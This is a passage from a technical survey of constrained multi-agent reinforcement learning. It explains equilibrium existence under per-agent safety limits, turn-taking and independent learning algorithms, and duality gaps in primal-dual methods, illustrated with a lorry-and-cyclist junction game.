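So whenever the lorry has no reason to change, the cyclist is over its limit of 0.4.

Braouezec and Kiani prove that every equilibrium in which players respect only their own limits is also an equilibrium when they must respect everyone's. Such a joint policy already meets all the limits, and a player that can't find anything better in the larger set $X_i$ can't find anything better in the smaller set $K_i$ either. Requiring players to respect each other's limits can therefore create equilibria but never removes any. In both of their applications, a pollution problem and a public-good problem, some cases have no equilibrium under individual constraints but do have one under mutual restraint.

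They describe this restraint as a binding agreement, which is the difficult part in practice. An engineer who programs both vehicles can build the cyclist's limit into the lorry's update. If the vehicles have different owners, the lorry's owner gives up $1-0.67=0.33$ of $p$ at $q=0.2$ to protect someone else, and may need a rule or a contract before agreeing. The lorry also needs the cyclist's cost function, limit and current policy, or at least a good estimate of how its own actions affect the cyclist's cost.

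When agents respect all limits, it is easy to prove that a constrained Nash equilibrium exists in a large class of games. Alatur and colleagues show that in a potential game, any joint policy that maximises the potential over the jointly safe set is such an equilibrium. Any change an agent is permitted to make keeps the joint policy in that set, so it cannot raise the potential or the agent's own return. For a team with a shared reward, the best safe joint policy is therefore always an equilibrium. At the junction, this policy is $(0.4,\,1)$. Other equilibria can be worse, such as $(0.8,\,0)$, whose reward is 43% lower.

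### The strong Slater condition

When agents respect only their own limits, proofs that an equilibrium exists usually assume that each agent can keep itself safe. *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games* uses a demanding version called the strong Slater condition. There must be a fixed margin $\eta>0$, and each agent $i$ must have some policy $v^i$ such that

$$J^i_j(v^i,\pi^{-i})\le c^i_j-\eta\quad\text{for every cost } j \text{ and all policies } \pi^{-i} \text{ of the others.}$$

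The policy $v^i$ is a fallback that the agent can choose before it knows what the others will do. If every agent uses its fallback, the joint policy is safe for everyone, so the condition also implies that the jointly safe set isn't empty.

The theorem covers games with private states in which all costs are long-run averages. Besides the strong Slater condition, it requires ergodicity, which here means that under any fixed policy, a player's state eventually settles into a long-run pattern that doesn't depend on where it started. Ergodicity fails for a robot that can fall into either of two pits and never leave, because its average cost depends on which pit it ends up in. Under the two conditions, there is a constrained Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state and don't change over time.

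To prove this, one fixes the policies of everyone except player $i$, who then faces an ordinary CMDP. One then searches over $z(y,a)$, the long-run fraction of time that the player spends in state $y$ taking action $a$, rather than over policies. Average costs are linear in these fractions, so finding a best reply is a linear programme, and the set of best replies is convex. Doing the same for every player gives a set of joint replies to each joint policy. A joint policy that belongs to its own set of replies is an equilibrium. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists if two conditions hold. The first is that every player always has a best reply. The second, called upper semi-continuity, is that if the others' policies approach a limit and the player's best replies to them also approach a limit, the limiting reply is a best reply to the limiting policies.

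The fallback ensures that a player always has a reply, because nothing the others do can empty its own-limit set. The margin prevents the jumps. If a slight change in the others' policies makes the player's current reply slightly unsafe, the player can restore safety by mixing in a little of the fallback, at a small loss of reward. Without a margin, this may be impossible.

Suppose that only collisions count towards the cyclist's limit and that the limit is zero, so that it needs $pq\le0$. Always waiting meets this limit, so the cyclist's set is never empty, but the limit leaves no slack. The cyclist must always wait for any $p$ above zero, but at $p=0$ it may always go, and does, so its best reply jumps from 0 to 1. Now suppose that the lorry prefers to go if the cyclist goes more than half the time and to wait otherwise. If the lorry ever goes, the cyclist always waits, so the lorry prefers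 to wait. But if the lorry always waits, the cyclist always goes, so the lorry prefers to go. There is therefore no equilibrium, even though both agents can always keep within their own limits. *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games* notes that upper semi-continuity can fail in this way even with a single player.

Reinforcement learning more often uses discounted costs than long-run averages, and in most problems the agents share a state. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021), in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, prove that equilibria exist for discounted games with very general state spaces, but they assume that each player's action contributes additively to rewards, costs and transitions. Collisions violate this assumption because they happen only when both agents go. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward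 absorbing Markov games*, drop the additivity assumption and treat games whose expected length is finite. Discounted games are a special case, because a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect on expected totals as a 10% chance at each step that the game ends.

The 2023 theorem also uses a weaker Slater condition. Whatever policies the others use, each player must have some policy that keeps it strictly within its own limits, but that policy can depend on what the others do. Suppose robots A and B pass each other in a two-lane corridor, and B has a separate limit of 0.3 on collisions in each lane. If A takes the left lane with probability $y$ and B with probability $x$, B's two costs are $xy$ and $(1-x)(1-y)$. B needs $x\le0.3$ if A always keeps left and $x\ge0.7$ if A always keeps right, so no single $x$ works against both and the strong condition fails. But if B can respond to A's policy,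 it can choose $x=1-y$, which keeps both costs at or below 0.25, so the weaker condition holds.

### How demanding the condition is

At the junction, the lorry satisfies the strong Slater condition because it can always wait, which keeps its cost at zero whatever the cyclist does and gives it a margin of 0.5. The cyclist satisfies neither version of the condition, because if the lorry always goes, the cyclist's cost is at least 0.5, which exceeds its limit even without a margin.

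This kind of failure is likely wherever one agent can harm another that is trying to avoid it. Jordan and Kamgarpour make the same objection to Gérard Debreu's 1952 existence theorem, which assumes that every player always has at least one permitted strategy. They call this restrictive, especially for safety constraints, because violations by some players may leave the others with no permitted response. The assumption is more reasonable for costs that an agent controls itself. A phone with a limit on its own battery use can always stop transmitting, but one that must keep data loss low may have no permitted strategy if its neighbours transmit at full power. In *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, player 1's constraints don't depend on player 2's strategy, and only player 2 needs the strong Slater condition.

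A designer can sometimes satisfy the strong Slater condition by adding a safe action. Suppose the cyclist can also get off and use the pavement, where it incurs no cost and earns no reward. The condition now holds with a margin of 0.4, and the game has an equilibrium even if each agent respects only its own limit. In this equilibrium, the lorry always goes, and the cyclist goes 40% of the time and gets off the other 60%. Each has a cost of 0.4, and the reward is 1.4, equal to the best reward that mutual restraint achieved without the pavement. However, the lorry never waits, which shows that an equilibrium can respect every agent's limits and still leave all the adapting to the agent most at risk, here the cyclist.

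The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the lorry's limit in the original game, without the pavement, is lowered from 0.5 to 0.3. The cyclist still has no fallback, since nothing it can do would protect it from a lorry that always goes. But the joint policy $(0.3,\,1)$ is now an equilibrium when each agent respects only its own limit. The cyclist always goes and can't do better. The lorry's own limit stops it from going more often, which happens to protect the cyclist too, keeping the cyclist's cost at 0.3.

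Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium can exist without any fallback if all players respect the same set of constraints. Their theorem requires that, with the others' strategies fixed, each player's reward and the slack in every constraint are concave functions of its own strategy, which makes every slice of the safe region convex. It also requires that wherever some constraints are exactly met, each player can change its strategy in a direction that relaxes all of them at once. The safe region as a whole may be non-convex, and some slices may be empty. J. B. Rosen's 1965 theorem also allowed empty slices but needed the whole region to be convex. When both agents respect all limits, the junction game meets Jordan and Kamgarpour's conditions but not Rosen's or Debreu's.

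The same problem arises in their proof as in a learning algorithm. The usual argument replaces every player's strategy with its best reply at once, but if the safe region is not convex, the resulting joint strategy may be unsafe, as it was at $(0.67,\,1)$. They therefore update one player at a time, so that each player replies to the strategies already updated and the joint strategy stays in the safe region.

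The theorem covers games in which each player chooses a strategy once. In Markov games, a player's expected reward and costs are generally not concave in its policy, and Jordan and Kamgarpour do not resolve that case. The lack of a result matters little for a team that shares one reward and respects all its members' limits, because the team's best safe joint policy is an equilibrium. It matters more for agents with different rewards and no potential function, where the known existence proofs for Markov games still rely on some form of the Slater condition.

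## Taking turns from a safe starting policy

If agents start from a safe joint policy, update one at a time and respect every limit, each new joint policy is also safe. The updates might go on forever, since one agent's improvement can give another a reason to change again. Alatur and colleagues prove that in constrained Markov potential games, where a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its own policy, the updates eventually stop.

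### One function for every agent's gain

Suppose each episode lasts $H$ steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Write $V_i(\boldsymbol{\pi})$ for agent $i$'s expected total reward over an episode. The game is a Markov potential game if there is a function $\Phi$ of the joint policy such that, for every agent $i$ and every change from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$,

$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

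A team's shared reward is the simplest potential, but agents with different rewards may have one too. In the junction game, suppose the lorry's reward is its own $p$ and the cyclist's is its own $q$. Then $\Phi=p+q$ is a potential, because a change in $p$ alone changes the lorry's reward and $\Phi$ by the same amount, and likewise for $q$ and the cyclist's reward. The two agents therefore make the same updates as a team with the shared reward $p+q$.

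Some games have no potential. For example, suppose a pursuer and a fugitive each choose left or right, and the pursuer wants their choices to match while the fugitive wants them to differ. One of them can always gain by switching, and after four switches they are back where they began. A potential would have to rise at each switch and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

A constrained Markov potential game is a Markov potential game with a list of costs and limits on them that every agent must respect. This covers per-agent limits if the list includes each agent's own limits. The agents don't need to know the potential function $\Phi$, which appears only in the proof.

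### The algorithm step by step

CA-CMPG (the CA stands for "coordinate ascent", which means improving one variable at a time) works as follows, for a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$:

1. The agents start with a safe joint policy.
2. Each agent looks for a better policy in its conditional safe set while the others keep theirs fixed. The policy it finds must come within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best one in that set. The agent records how much it would gain by switching.
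3. If the largest gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, the agent with that gain switches. The others discard the policies they found, and all return to step 2.
4. If no gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, the algorithm stops.

The others discard their new policies because adopting them all at once could be unsafe, as it was at $(0.67,\,1)$ in the previous section.

In step 2 each agent solves an ordinary CMDP. With the other agents' policies fixed, their actions are just another source of chance, so the agent can average over them. Each cost becomes

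$$\tilde{C}_j(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\,C_j(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

and the agent averages the rewards and the probabilities of the next state in the same way. For example, if the cyclist goes 20% of the time, the lorry's decision to go costs the cyclist $0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5=0.6$ on average. The cyclist's limit then requires $0.6\,p\le0.4$, which gives the same bound on $p$ as before.

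### Why it stays safe and why it stops

Every joint policy along the way is safe because only one agent moves at a time, within its conditional safe set.

To see why the algorithm stops, note that each move raises the mover's own return by more than $\varepsilon/2$, and therefore raises $\Phi$ by the same amount. But $\Phi$ can't rise for ever. To compare any joint policy with the starting one, swap the agents' policies one at a time. Each swap changes that agent's return, and hence $\Phi$, by at most $H$, so $\Phi$ can never be more than $nH$ above its starting value. The number of rounds is therefore at most

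$$\frac{nH}{\varepsilon/2}=\frac{2nH}{\varepsilon}.$$

With two agents, six steps and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is 240 rounds. If the agents share one reward, $\Phi$ lies between 0 and $H$, and the bound falls to $2H/\varepsilon$ for any number of agents, which is 120 rounds in this example.

When the algorithm stops, no agent has found a gain above $\varepsilon/2$, and each search may have missed at most another $\varepsilon/2$. So no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by a permitted change, and the result is a constrained Nash equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$.

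The proof depends on the CMDP solver returning a policy that is exactly safe. Many solvers allow a small violation, and Alatur and colleagues warn that the team may then get stuck at an unsafe policy. For example, suppose the lorry and cyclist are at $(0.667,\,0.2)$, where the cyclist is exactly at its limit, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. A slightly inaccurate solver returns $p=0.68$ for the lorry. The lorry gains 0.013, which exceeds $\varepsilon/2=0.01$, so it switches to this policy, and the cyclist's cost rises to 0.408. To restore safety, the lorry would have to give up the 0.013 or the cyclist would have to lower $q$ by about 0.024. Either change lowers the reward, so the algorithm makes neither and stops with the cyclist over its limit.

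A natural remedy is to give the solver a slightly lower limit, so that the agent stays within the real limit despite the solver's errors. This works only if the agent can get below the lower limit, which is one reason the results for unknown environments assume some slack.

### What the largest-gain rule does at the junction

From $(0.4,\,0.2)$ the lorry can move to $p=0.667$, a gain of 0.267, and the cyclist can move to $q=1$, a gain of 0.8. Under the rule, the cyclist moves first, the order that worked better in the previous section, and the algorithm stops after that one move with the best possible reward of 1.4.

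But the rule only compares immediate gains, so it can also choose badly. Suppose the pair starts at $(0,\,0.5)$. The lorry can gain 0.533 and the cyclist 0.5, so the lorry moves. At $(0.533,\,0.5)$ the cyclist is exactly at its limit and neither can improve. The reward is 1.03, but they would have reached 1.4 if the cyclist had gone first.

The algorithm stops at once if it starts from $(0.667,\,0.2)$, the poor equilibrium that the pair reached when the lorry went first. The theorem guarantees only an equilibrium, and Alatur and colleagues state that their algorithm may not find the joint policy with the highest potential.

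### Learning from data

So far the agents have known how the environment works. If they don't, they have to estimate their gains by trying policies out. For this case Alatur and colleagues require a solver accurate to within $\varepsilon/4$, allow up to $4nH/\varepsilon$ rounds, and have the agents run each policy for

$$M=\frac{32H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{32n^2H}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

episodes, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. With two agents, six steps, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 1.4 million episodes for each policy they evaluate. These are worst-case figures, and a real problem may need far fewer.

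The solver also needs data, and the amount depends on whether the agents have a simulator they can set to any state and action. The table gives the leading term of each bound, omitting logarithms. $|S|$ is the number of states, and $|A_i|$ is the number of agent $i$'s actions.

| | Samples needed | If $\varepsilon$ is halved |
|---|---|---|
| With a simulator | $n\lvert S\rvert H^{8}\sum_i\lvert A_i\rvert\,/\,(\varepsilon^3\zeta^2)$ | 8 times as many |
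| Without one, exploring safely | $n\lvert S\rvert^2H^{10}\sum_i\lvert A_i\rvert\,/\,(\varepsilon^5c^2)$ | 32 times as many |

Both bounds depend on the sum of the agents' numbers of actions, not the product, so ten agents with five actions each contribute 50 rather than almost ten million. However, $|S|$ counts states of the whole environment. Ten robots on a grid of 16 cells have about a trillion possible arrangements, so the bounds are practical only for small problems.

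The constant $\zeta$ measures how much slack an agent can secure in the worst case:

$$\zeta=\min_i\ \min_{\pi_{-i}}\ \max_{\pi_i}\ \big(d-J_C(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big).$$

$\zeta$ must be positive, a requirement similar to the Slater conditions in the previous section. The junction game does not meet this requirement, for the same reason as before, and its $\zeta$ is at most $-0.1$.

Without a simulator, the agents have to learn by acting, and every policy they try should be safe. So whenever the other agents' policies are part of some safe joint policy, each agent needs a safe starting policy with slack of at least $c$. At the junction, the lorry's $p=0.8$ is part of the safe pair $(0.8,\,0)$, but it leaves the cyclist no slack.

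These two bounds also cover only one limit. Alatur and colleagues point out that this restriction comes from the solvers they use, not from CA-CMPG. A team whose agents each have their own limits has more than one, so neither bound applies to it as it stands.

### Two small experiments

Alatur and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 4×4 grid with known rules. Two agents started in the bottom left cell and tried to reach a target worth 10, and their shared objective was the sum of their rewards. They incurred a cost of 1 whenever they shared a cell other than the start or the target. Episodes lasted six steps, and the limit on the expected cost was 0.1.

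Over 20 runs, the agents began with a policy that never led to a collision and finished with an average cost close to 0.1. In the policy that the paper illustrates, they collided once with probability 0.1, so they used all the risk they were allowed. When Alatur and colleagues instead solved the problem directly with multipliers, one of the solutions had a collision every time. (The next section explains why multipliers can fail in these games.)

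The other test had eight agents that did not share a reward. It had two states, safe and unsafe, and four actions, and an agent received a higher reward for choosing the same action as many others. The agents incurred a cost of 1 if more than half of them chose the same action in the unsafe state at the first of two steps. Over 50 runs, the gains again fell to zero. This test is weak evidence about safety because, by the paper's description, the first state is unsafe only half the time, so the expected cost can't exceed 0.5, which was also the limit.

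In the grid test, the algorithm does keep to a limit that matters. But a collision counts as a single cost shared by the pair, so either both agents are within their limits or both are over.

### Finding the first safe policy

The agents need a safe joint policy before they can take turns, and finding one can be as hard as the rest of the problem. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite a 1986 result by Hans Witsenhausen to show that the search is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. This is true even for two players with constraints as simple as those at the junction, where each cost is linear in either player's probability when the other's is fixed.

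A safe starting policy is easy to find in some cases. If there is only one limit, Alatur and colleagues treat the team as a single agent and look for the joint policy with the lowest cost. This is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is optimal. Such a policy always splits into separate policies, because each agent can carry out its own part of the prescribed joint action. If the lowest-cost policy breaks the limit, no safe policy exists. The search is also easy when each agent's state depends only on its own actions and the team's cost is a sum of the agents' separate contributions, since each agent can then minimize its own contribution.

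The single-limit method doesn't extend to per-agent limits. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow bridge, and a car incurs a cost of 1 if it waits or if both go. Each car's expected cost has a limit of 0.8. If one car always goes and the other always waits, the total cost is 1, the lowest possible, but the waiting car exceeds its limit. If each independently goes half the time, each has an expected cost of $0.5+0.25=0.75$ and both are safe, but their total is 1.5, so a team that minimised its total cost would never find this policy.

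In practice there may be an obvious safe policy, such as every agent staying put. At the junction, $(0,\,0)$ has a cost of zero. But staying put can itself be dangerous, as it would be for aircraft or cars on a motorway.

### What waiting for turns costs

In each round all $n$ agents solve a CMDP, and at most one of them uses its solution. With up to $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds, the agents may have to solve $2n^2H/\varepsilon$ CMDPs. With six steps and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 12,000 for ten agents and 1.2 million for a hundred.

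With a known model or separate copies of a simulator, the agents can solve their problems at the same time. Agents that learn in the real environment have to take turns experimenting, because each needs the others to keep their policies fixed while it does so. They also have to compare their gains and agree on who moves. The proof only requires the mover's gain to exceed $\varepsilon/2$, so the agents could skip the comparison and let the first one to find such a gain move immediately, though they would still need to know whose turn it was.

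Turn-taking also works, with a weaker guarantee, when no exact potential exists. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has an approximate potential. When one agent changes its policy, the change in this potential matches that agent's gain to within some error $\alpha$. The error is small, for instance, when team members share a reward but each also has a slight private interest.

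In 2024 Das and Eksin, in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, applied the largest-gain rule to such games with limits on discounted costs. If an agent measures a gain above $\varepsilon/2$, and each of the two returns it compares may be wrong by $\varepsilon/8$, the true gain is above $\varepsilon/4$. The potential then rises by more than $\varepsilon/4-\alpha$. This lower bound is positive only if $\varepsilon>4\alpha$, so the method can't guarantee a more accurate equilibrium than that. With two agents, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.3$, their bound is 533 rounds for an exact potential and about 1,600 for $\alpha=0.05$, and there is no guarantee at $\alpha=0.075$, where $\varepsilon=4\alpha$.

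### Learning without turns

Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, let all the agents update at once. Each agent sees the state, its own action, its own reward and the cost, but not what the others do. This can work because the direction of change in an agent's policy that raises its own return fastest is also the one that raises the potential $\Phi$ fastest. When all the agents follow these directions together, they climb $\Phi$ as if one controller were moving them.

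The difficulty is the limit, since steps that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Their algorithm, iProxCMPG, therefore replaces the original problem with a series of easier ones. From the current joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}^t$, the agents look for the policy that maximises

$$\Phi(\boldsymbol{\pi})-\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\boldsymbol{\pi}-\boldsymbol{\pi}^t\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\boldsymbol{\pi})+\frac{1}{2\eta}\|\boldsymbol{\pi}-\boldsymbol{\pi}^t\|^2+\beta\le d.$$

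Here $\|\boldsymbol{\pi}-\boldsymbol{\pi}^t\|$ is the distance between the two policies' action probabilities, $\eta$ sets how freely the policy can change, and $\beta$ is a small safety margin. Subtracting a penalty for distance makes this a proximal step. The distance also counts towards the limit, so a large change is allowed only if it leaves a lot of slack. This is called a regularised constraint. If $\eta$ is small enough, the added terms outweigh the irregular shape of $\Phi$ and $J_C$, and each of the easier problems has a single best solution that gradient methods can find.

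At the junction, if the cyclist's cost is the one that matters and both agents observe it, the best proximal step from $(0.4,\,0.2)$ with $\eta=1$ and $\beta=0.01$ goes to about $(0.49,\,0.40)$. Both agents move, and the cyclist's cost is 0.34. The distance term uses another 0.05 of the limit, and the margin uses the last 0.01.

The agents find this step without communicating, using a switching gradient method. They make many small updates and estimate the current cost before each one. If the cost is within a slightly relaxed limit, every agent changes its policy to raise its own return; otherwise, they all change their policies to lower the cost. Each update also pulls the policies towards their starting point, $\boldsymbol{\pi}^t$, to keep them close to it. The relaxation shrinks to zero over the updates.

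By moving together, the lorry and the cyclist can leave the equilibrium they reached by taking turns. Suppose they start just inside the limit near $(0.667,\,0.2)$, and ignore the pull towards the old policy. Both raise their probabilities by 0.01, which takes the cyclist over its limit. To bring the cost back down, each then lowers its probability in proportion to its effect on the cost, which is 0.6 for the lorry and 0.33 for the cyclist. So $p$ falls by about 0.012 and $q$ by about 0.007, which leaves $p$ 0.002 lower and $q$ 0.003 higher than at the start. If they keep doing this, they move along the limit towards $(0.4,\,1)$. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, and $(0.667,\,0.2)$ is already one.

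The drawback is that the small updates may cross the limit during learning. Jordan and Kamgarpour point out that the method doesn't guarantee safe intermediate policies. Their own barrier method, described in the previous section, would make the same gradual change at the junction while staying inside the limit.

### What the independent method assumes

iProxCMPG also needs a safe starting policy, and that policy must have some slack. In addition, Jordan and colleagues assume a uniform Slater condition. From any joint policy with slack, however little, there must be another whose regularised cost is at least a fixed $\zeta$ below the limit. (This $\zeta$ is a different constant from the one above.) Without this condition, the agents could reach a policy near the limit from which no modest change would lower the cost, even though safer policies existed far away.

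The junction game meets this condition, although it failed the one for CA-CMPG's sample bounds. Whenever the cyclist is near its limit, the lorry can lower the cyclist's cost by going less often. The condition requires only that the agents can lower the cost together, so it holds even though the cyclist can't do so alone.

Under these conditions, and if the starting states cover every state the agents might visit, at least one of the policies the algorithm produces is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in expectation. This takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ updates with exact gradients, or about $1/\varepsilon^7$ samples when gradients are estimated from data. CA-CMPG with safe exploration takes about $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies its samples by 32, compared with 128 for this algorithm. Jordan and colleagues note that the best comparable methods for games without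 limits need $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples for independent learning and $1/\varepsilon^3$ for turn-taking, so limits add a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ in both cases. They leave open whether this gap can be narrowed.

The agents aren't completely independent either. They must all run the same algorithm, and at the end of each proximal step they must use a shared random number to choose the same recent small update to continue from.

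The main restriction for per-agent limits is that all agents must have the same cost. The switching works only if every agent can tell whether the limit holds, and a lorry that observes only its own cost can't tell whether the cyclist is over its limit. If the agents have the same cost but different limits, Jordan and colleagues suggest using the strictest one. They leave different costs to future work, but say that handling several common costs would need only minor changes to the method. So the method could probably handle per-agent limits if every agent communicated its costs to the others after each episode.

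They simulated two settings with two, four and eight agents. In the first, factories chose between clean and dirty production under a pollution tax, with a shared limit to keep total output from falling too low. In the second, small electricity producers decided how much to sell, with a shared limit on the total supplied. Learning converged in both settings, and the agents met the limits approximately or on average.

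### Work from 2025 and 2026

Jordan and Kamgarpour tested their barrier method on a routing problem with five players and capacity limits on two of the links. The players updated at the same time and never exceeded either capacity. This is probably the closest anyone has come to combining simultaneous learning with safety throughout, but no one has yet extended it to Markov games.

Other recent work returns to multipliers. Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025) study a single shared limit in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* and give a Slater condition under which they say multipliers work. Das, Paternain and colleagues (2025) propose a "Lagrangian game" in *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*.

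Without safety limits, agents can now learn with much less coordination. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) presents a method in which each player learns from every step of one continuous run while observing only its own state, action and reward. The method doesn't require a potential function or turn-taking, and the amount of data it needs depends on the size of each player's own state space instead of the joint one. But the players can affect one another only through their rewards, and for general rewards the guarantee is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Adding per-agent limits would bring back the problem that turn-taking solves, because a player that can't observe the others' costs can't tell when its own learning puts them at risk.

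## Penalising violations and dividing a shared cost

A learning algorithm can penalise cost and let the agents trade it off against reward, instead of restricting them to safe policies. The agents then don't have to take turns or start from a safe policy, though they may break their limits while they learn. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the mainstream approach for cooperating teams. With several agents, however, the designer has to decide which agents to penalise for which costs, and in some games no choice of penalty weights leads to the best safe policy.

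### One price for each limit

The method gives every limit its own multiplier and combines the reward and the limits in one function, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\boldsymbol{\pi},\boldsymbol{\lambda})=J(\boldsymbol{\pi})-\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda^i_j\,\big(J^i_j(\boldsymbol{\pi})-c^i_j\big).$$

The algorithm is called "primal-dual" because the policies are the primal variables and the multipliers are the dual variables. It alternates between two steps. It first updates the policies in a direction that raises $\mathcal{L}$, then updates each multiplier by the same rule as for a single agent, increasing it while its limit is violated.

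One option is to penalise each agent only for its own costs, as in the individual-limit version of the method that Aydeniz and colleagues tested, where each agent has its own multiplier. This is reasonable if agents control their own costs, but it fails at the junction. Suppose the lorry and the cyclist share the reward $p+q$ and are at $(0.8,\,0.5)$, where the lorry is within its limit and the cyclist is over. The lorry is not penalised, so it goes more often. The cyclist's multiplier rises, so the cyclist goes less often, which gives the lorry more slack. The pair can end up with the lorry always going and the cyclist always waiting. The cyclist's cost is then 0.5, still over its limit of 0.4, and its multiplier rises for ever because the cyclist is the only agent penalised for this cost and can't lower it any further.

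The Lagrangian itself requires something different. Alatur and colleagues prove that once the multipliers are fixed, the agents face a potential game without limits, in which agent $i$'s reward becomes

$$\tilde r_i=r_i-\sum_{j}\lambda_j c_j.$$

The sum covers every limit in the game, so each agent is penalised for the others' costs as well as its own. The lorry is now penalised whenever it endangers the cyclist. If the cyclist always goes, each time the lorry goes it adds 1 to the reward and 1 to the cyclist's cost, so the lorry is indifferent when the cyclist's multiplier is 1. It always goes when the multiplier is below 1 and never goes when it is above 1. As the multiplier moves up and down around 1, the lorry goes 40% of the time on average and the cyclist always goes. The pair therefore reaches the best safe joint policy, $(0.4,\,1)$, but only on average, as the delivery driver did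 in the single-agent example.

### When no price leads to the best safe policy

Alatur and colleagues give a small game in which even the average is out of reach. Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2 and share a reward:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 3 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 2 | 4 |

They incur a cost of 1 if both play action 2 and no cost otherwise, and the limit on the expected cost is 0.5. If the agents play action 2 with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the expected reward is

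$$3-x-y+3xy,\qquad\text{and the limit requires } xy\le 0.5.$$

For any value of $xy$, the sum $x+y$ is smallest when $x=y$, so the agents should use the same probability. The best choice that satisfies the limit is $x=y=\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$, which earns about 3.09, slightly more than the 3 earned when both agents always play action 1.

Now consider what the agents do at a given multiplier $\lambda$. The Lagrangian is

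$$3-x-y+3xy+\lambda\,(0.5-xy).$$

If one agent's probability is fixed, this is linear in the other's, so some pair of pure actions always gives the highest value. The value is $3+0.5\lambda$ if both play 1 and $4-0.5\lambda$ if both play 2, and the mismatched pairs are never best. The agents therefore both play 2 when $\lambda<1$, incurring a cost of 1, twice the limit, and both play 1 when $\lambda>1$, incurring no cost. At $\lambda=1$ the safe pair and the unsafe pair tie at 3.5.

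This 3.5 is the dual value, the smallest maximum of the Lagrangian over all choices of multiplier. It is never below the best safe reward, because a policy within its limits has a Lagrangian at least as high as its reward. The difference between the two is the duality gap, here about $3.5-3.09=0.41$.

An algorithm that follows the multiplier will switch back and forth between the two pairs. The multiplier rises by as much when both agents play 2 as it falls when both play 1, so about half of the policies the algorithm produces are unsafe, and whether the final one is safe depends on when the algorithm stops. The best independent policy, with probabilities of 0.71, doesn't maximise the Lagrangian for any value of the multiplier. Averaging each agent's behaviour over time doesn't help either, because each agent then plays each action half the time, independently of the other. This gives a cost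 of 0.25 but a reward of 2.75, which is less than the agents would get by always playing action 1. In the previous section's grid test, the solution that collided every time was probably an unsafe tie of the same kind.

### Why a shared coin toss closes the gap

Suppose the two agents see the same coin toss and both play action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails. They never mismatch, so the expected reward is $(3+4)/2=3.5$ and the expected cost is exactly 0.5. The dual value is therefore the reward of a policy that is safe but requires the agents to coordinate.

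Chen and colleagues show that this is true in general for cooperating teams. First, once the multipliers are fixed, the team has an ordinary MDP without limits, so some best policy splits into separate policies for the agents, as in the search for a first safe policy. Allowing shared coin tosses therefore doesn't change the highest value for any choice of multipliers, so it doesn't change the dual value either. Second, a team with shared coin tosses can act as one agent, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for one agent. The dual value is therefore the highest value that a coordinated team can safely achieve. The gap is positive exactly when every best coordinated policy correlates the agents' actions.

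The junction game has no gap because, under its best coordinated policy, the cyclist always goes and only the lorry has to randomise, so the two don't need to coordinate.

A single agent avoids the problem because its task is a linear programme in the long-run frequencies of states and actions, as in the existence proof described earlier. For a team of independent agents, these frequencies must also split into one factor per agent, which adds an equation for each state and joint action. These equations are quadratic and make the set of permitted frequencies non-convex. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the resulting problem, although removing either the limits or the independence requirement makes it tractable.

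More slack doesn't remove the gap. In the matrix game, either agent can bring the cost to zero by playing action 1, whatever the other does, so the game satisfies even the strong Slater condition, with a margin of 0.5. Any condition that guarantees a zero gap must therefore require more than strong Slater.

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the constraint violations of a primal-dual algorithm's output. After $T$ updates, the expected violations, each weighted by the largest permitted multiplier, add up to at most a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus twice the duality gap. More training shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't reduce the duality gap.

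They propose an alternative that works on the policies directly, without multipliers. Its error also contains a term that training doesn't remove, which depends on how well each agent can estimate an action's advantage without reference to the others' actions. In one of their examples, the primal-dual algorithm always produces an unsafe policy while the direct method converges to the best one. In another, the reverse happens.

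The problem becomes much easier if the designer can supply a common random signal. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, show that when agents with different rewards can correlate their actions, a constrained correlated equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. No polynomial-time method is known for constrained Nash equilibria. Their primal-dual algorithm reduces both the duality gap and the constraint violation at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. The signal could come from the environment. For example, two drivers who see the same traffic light can coordinate without communicating, because the light is part of the state on which their policies depend.

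### Exchanging prices over a network

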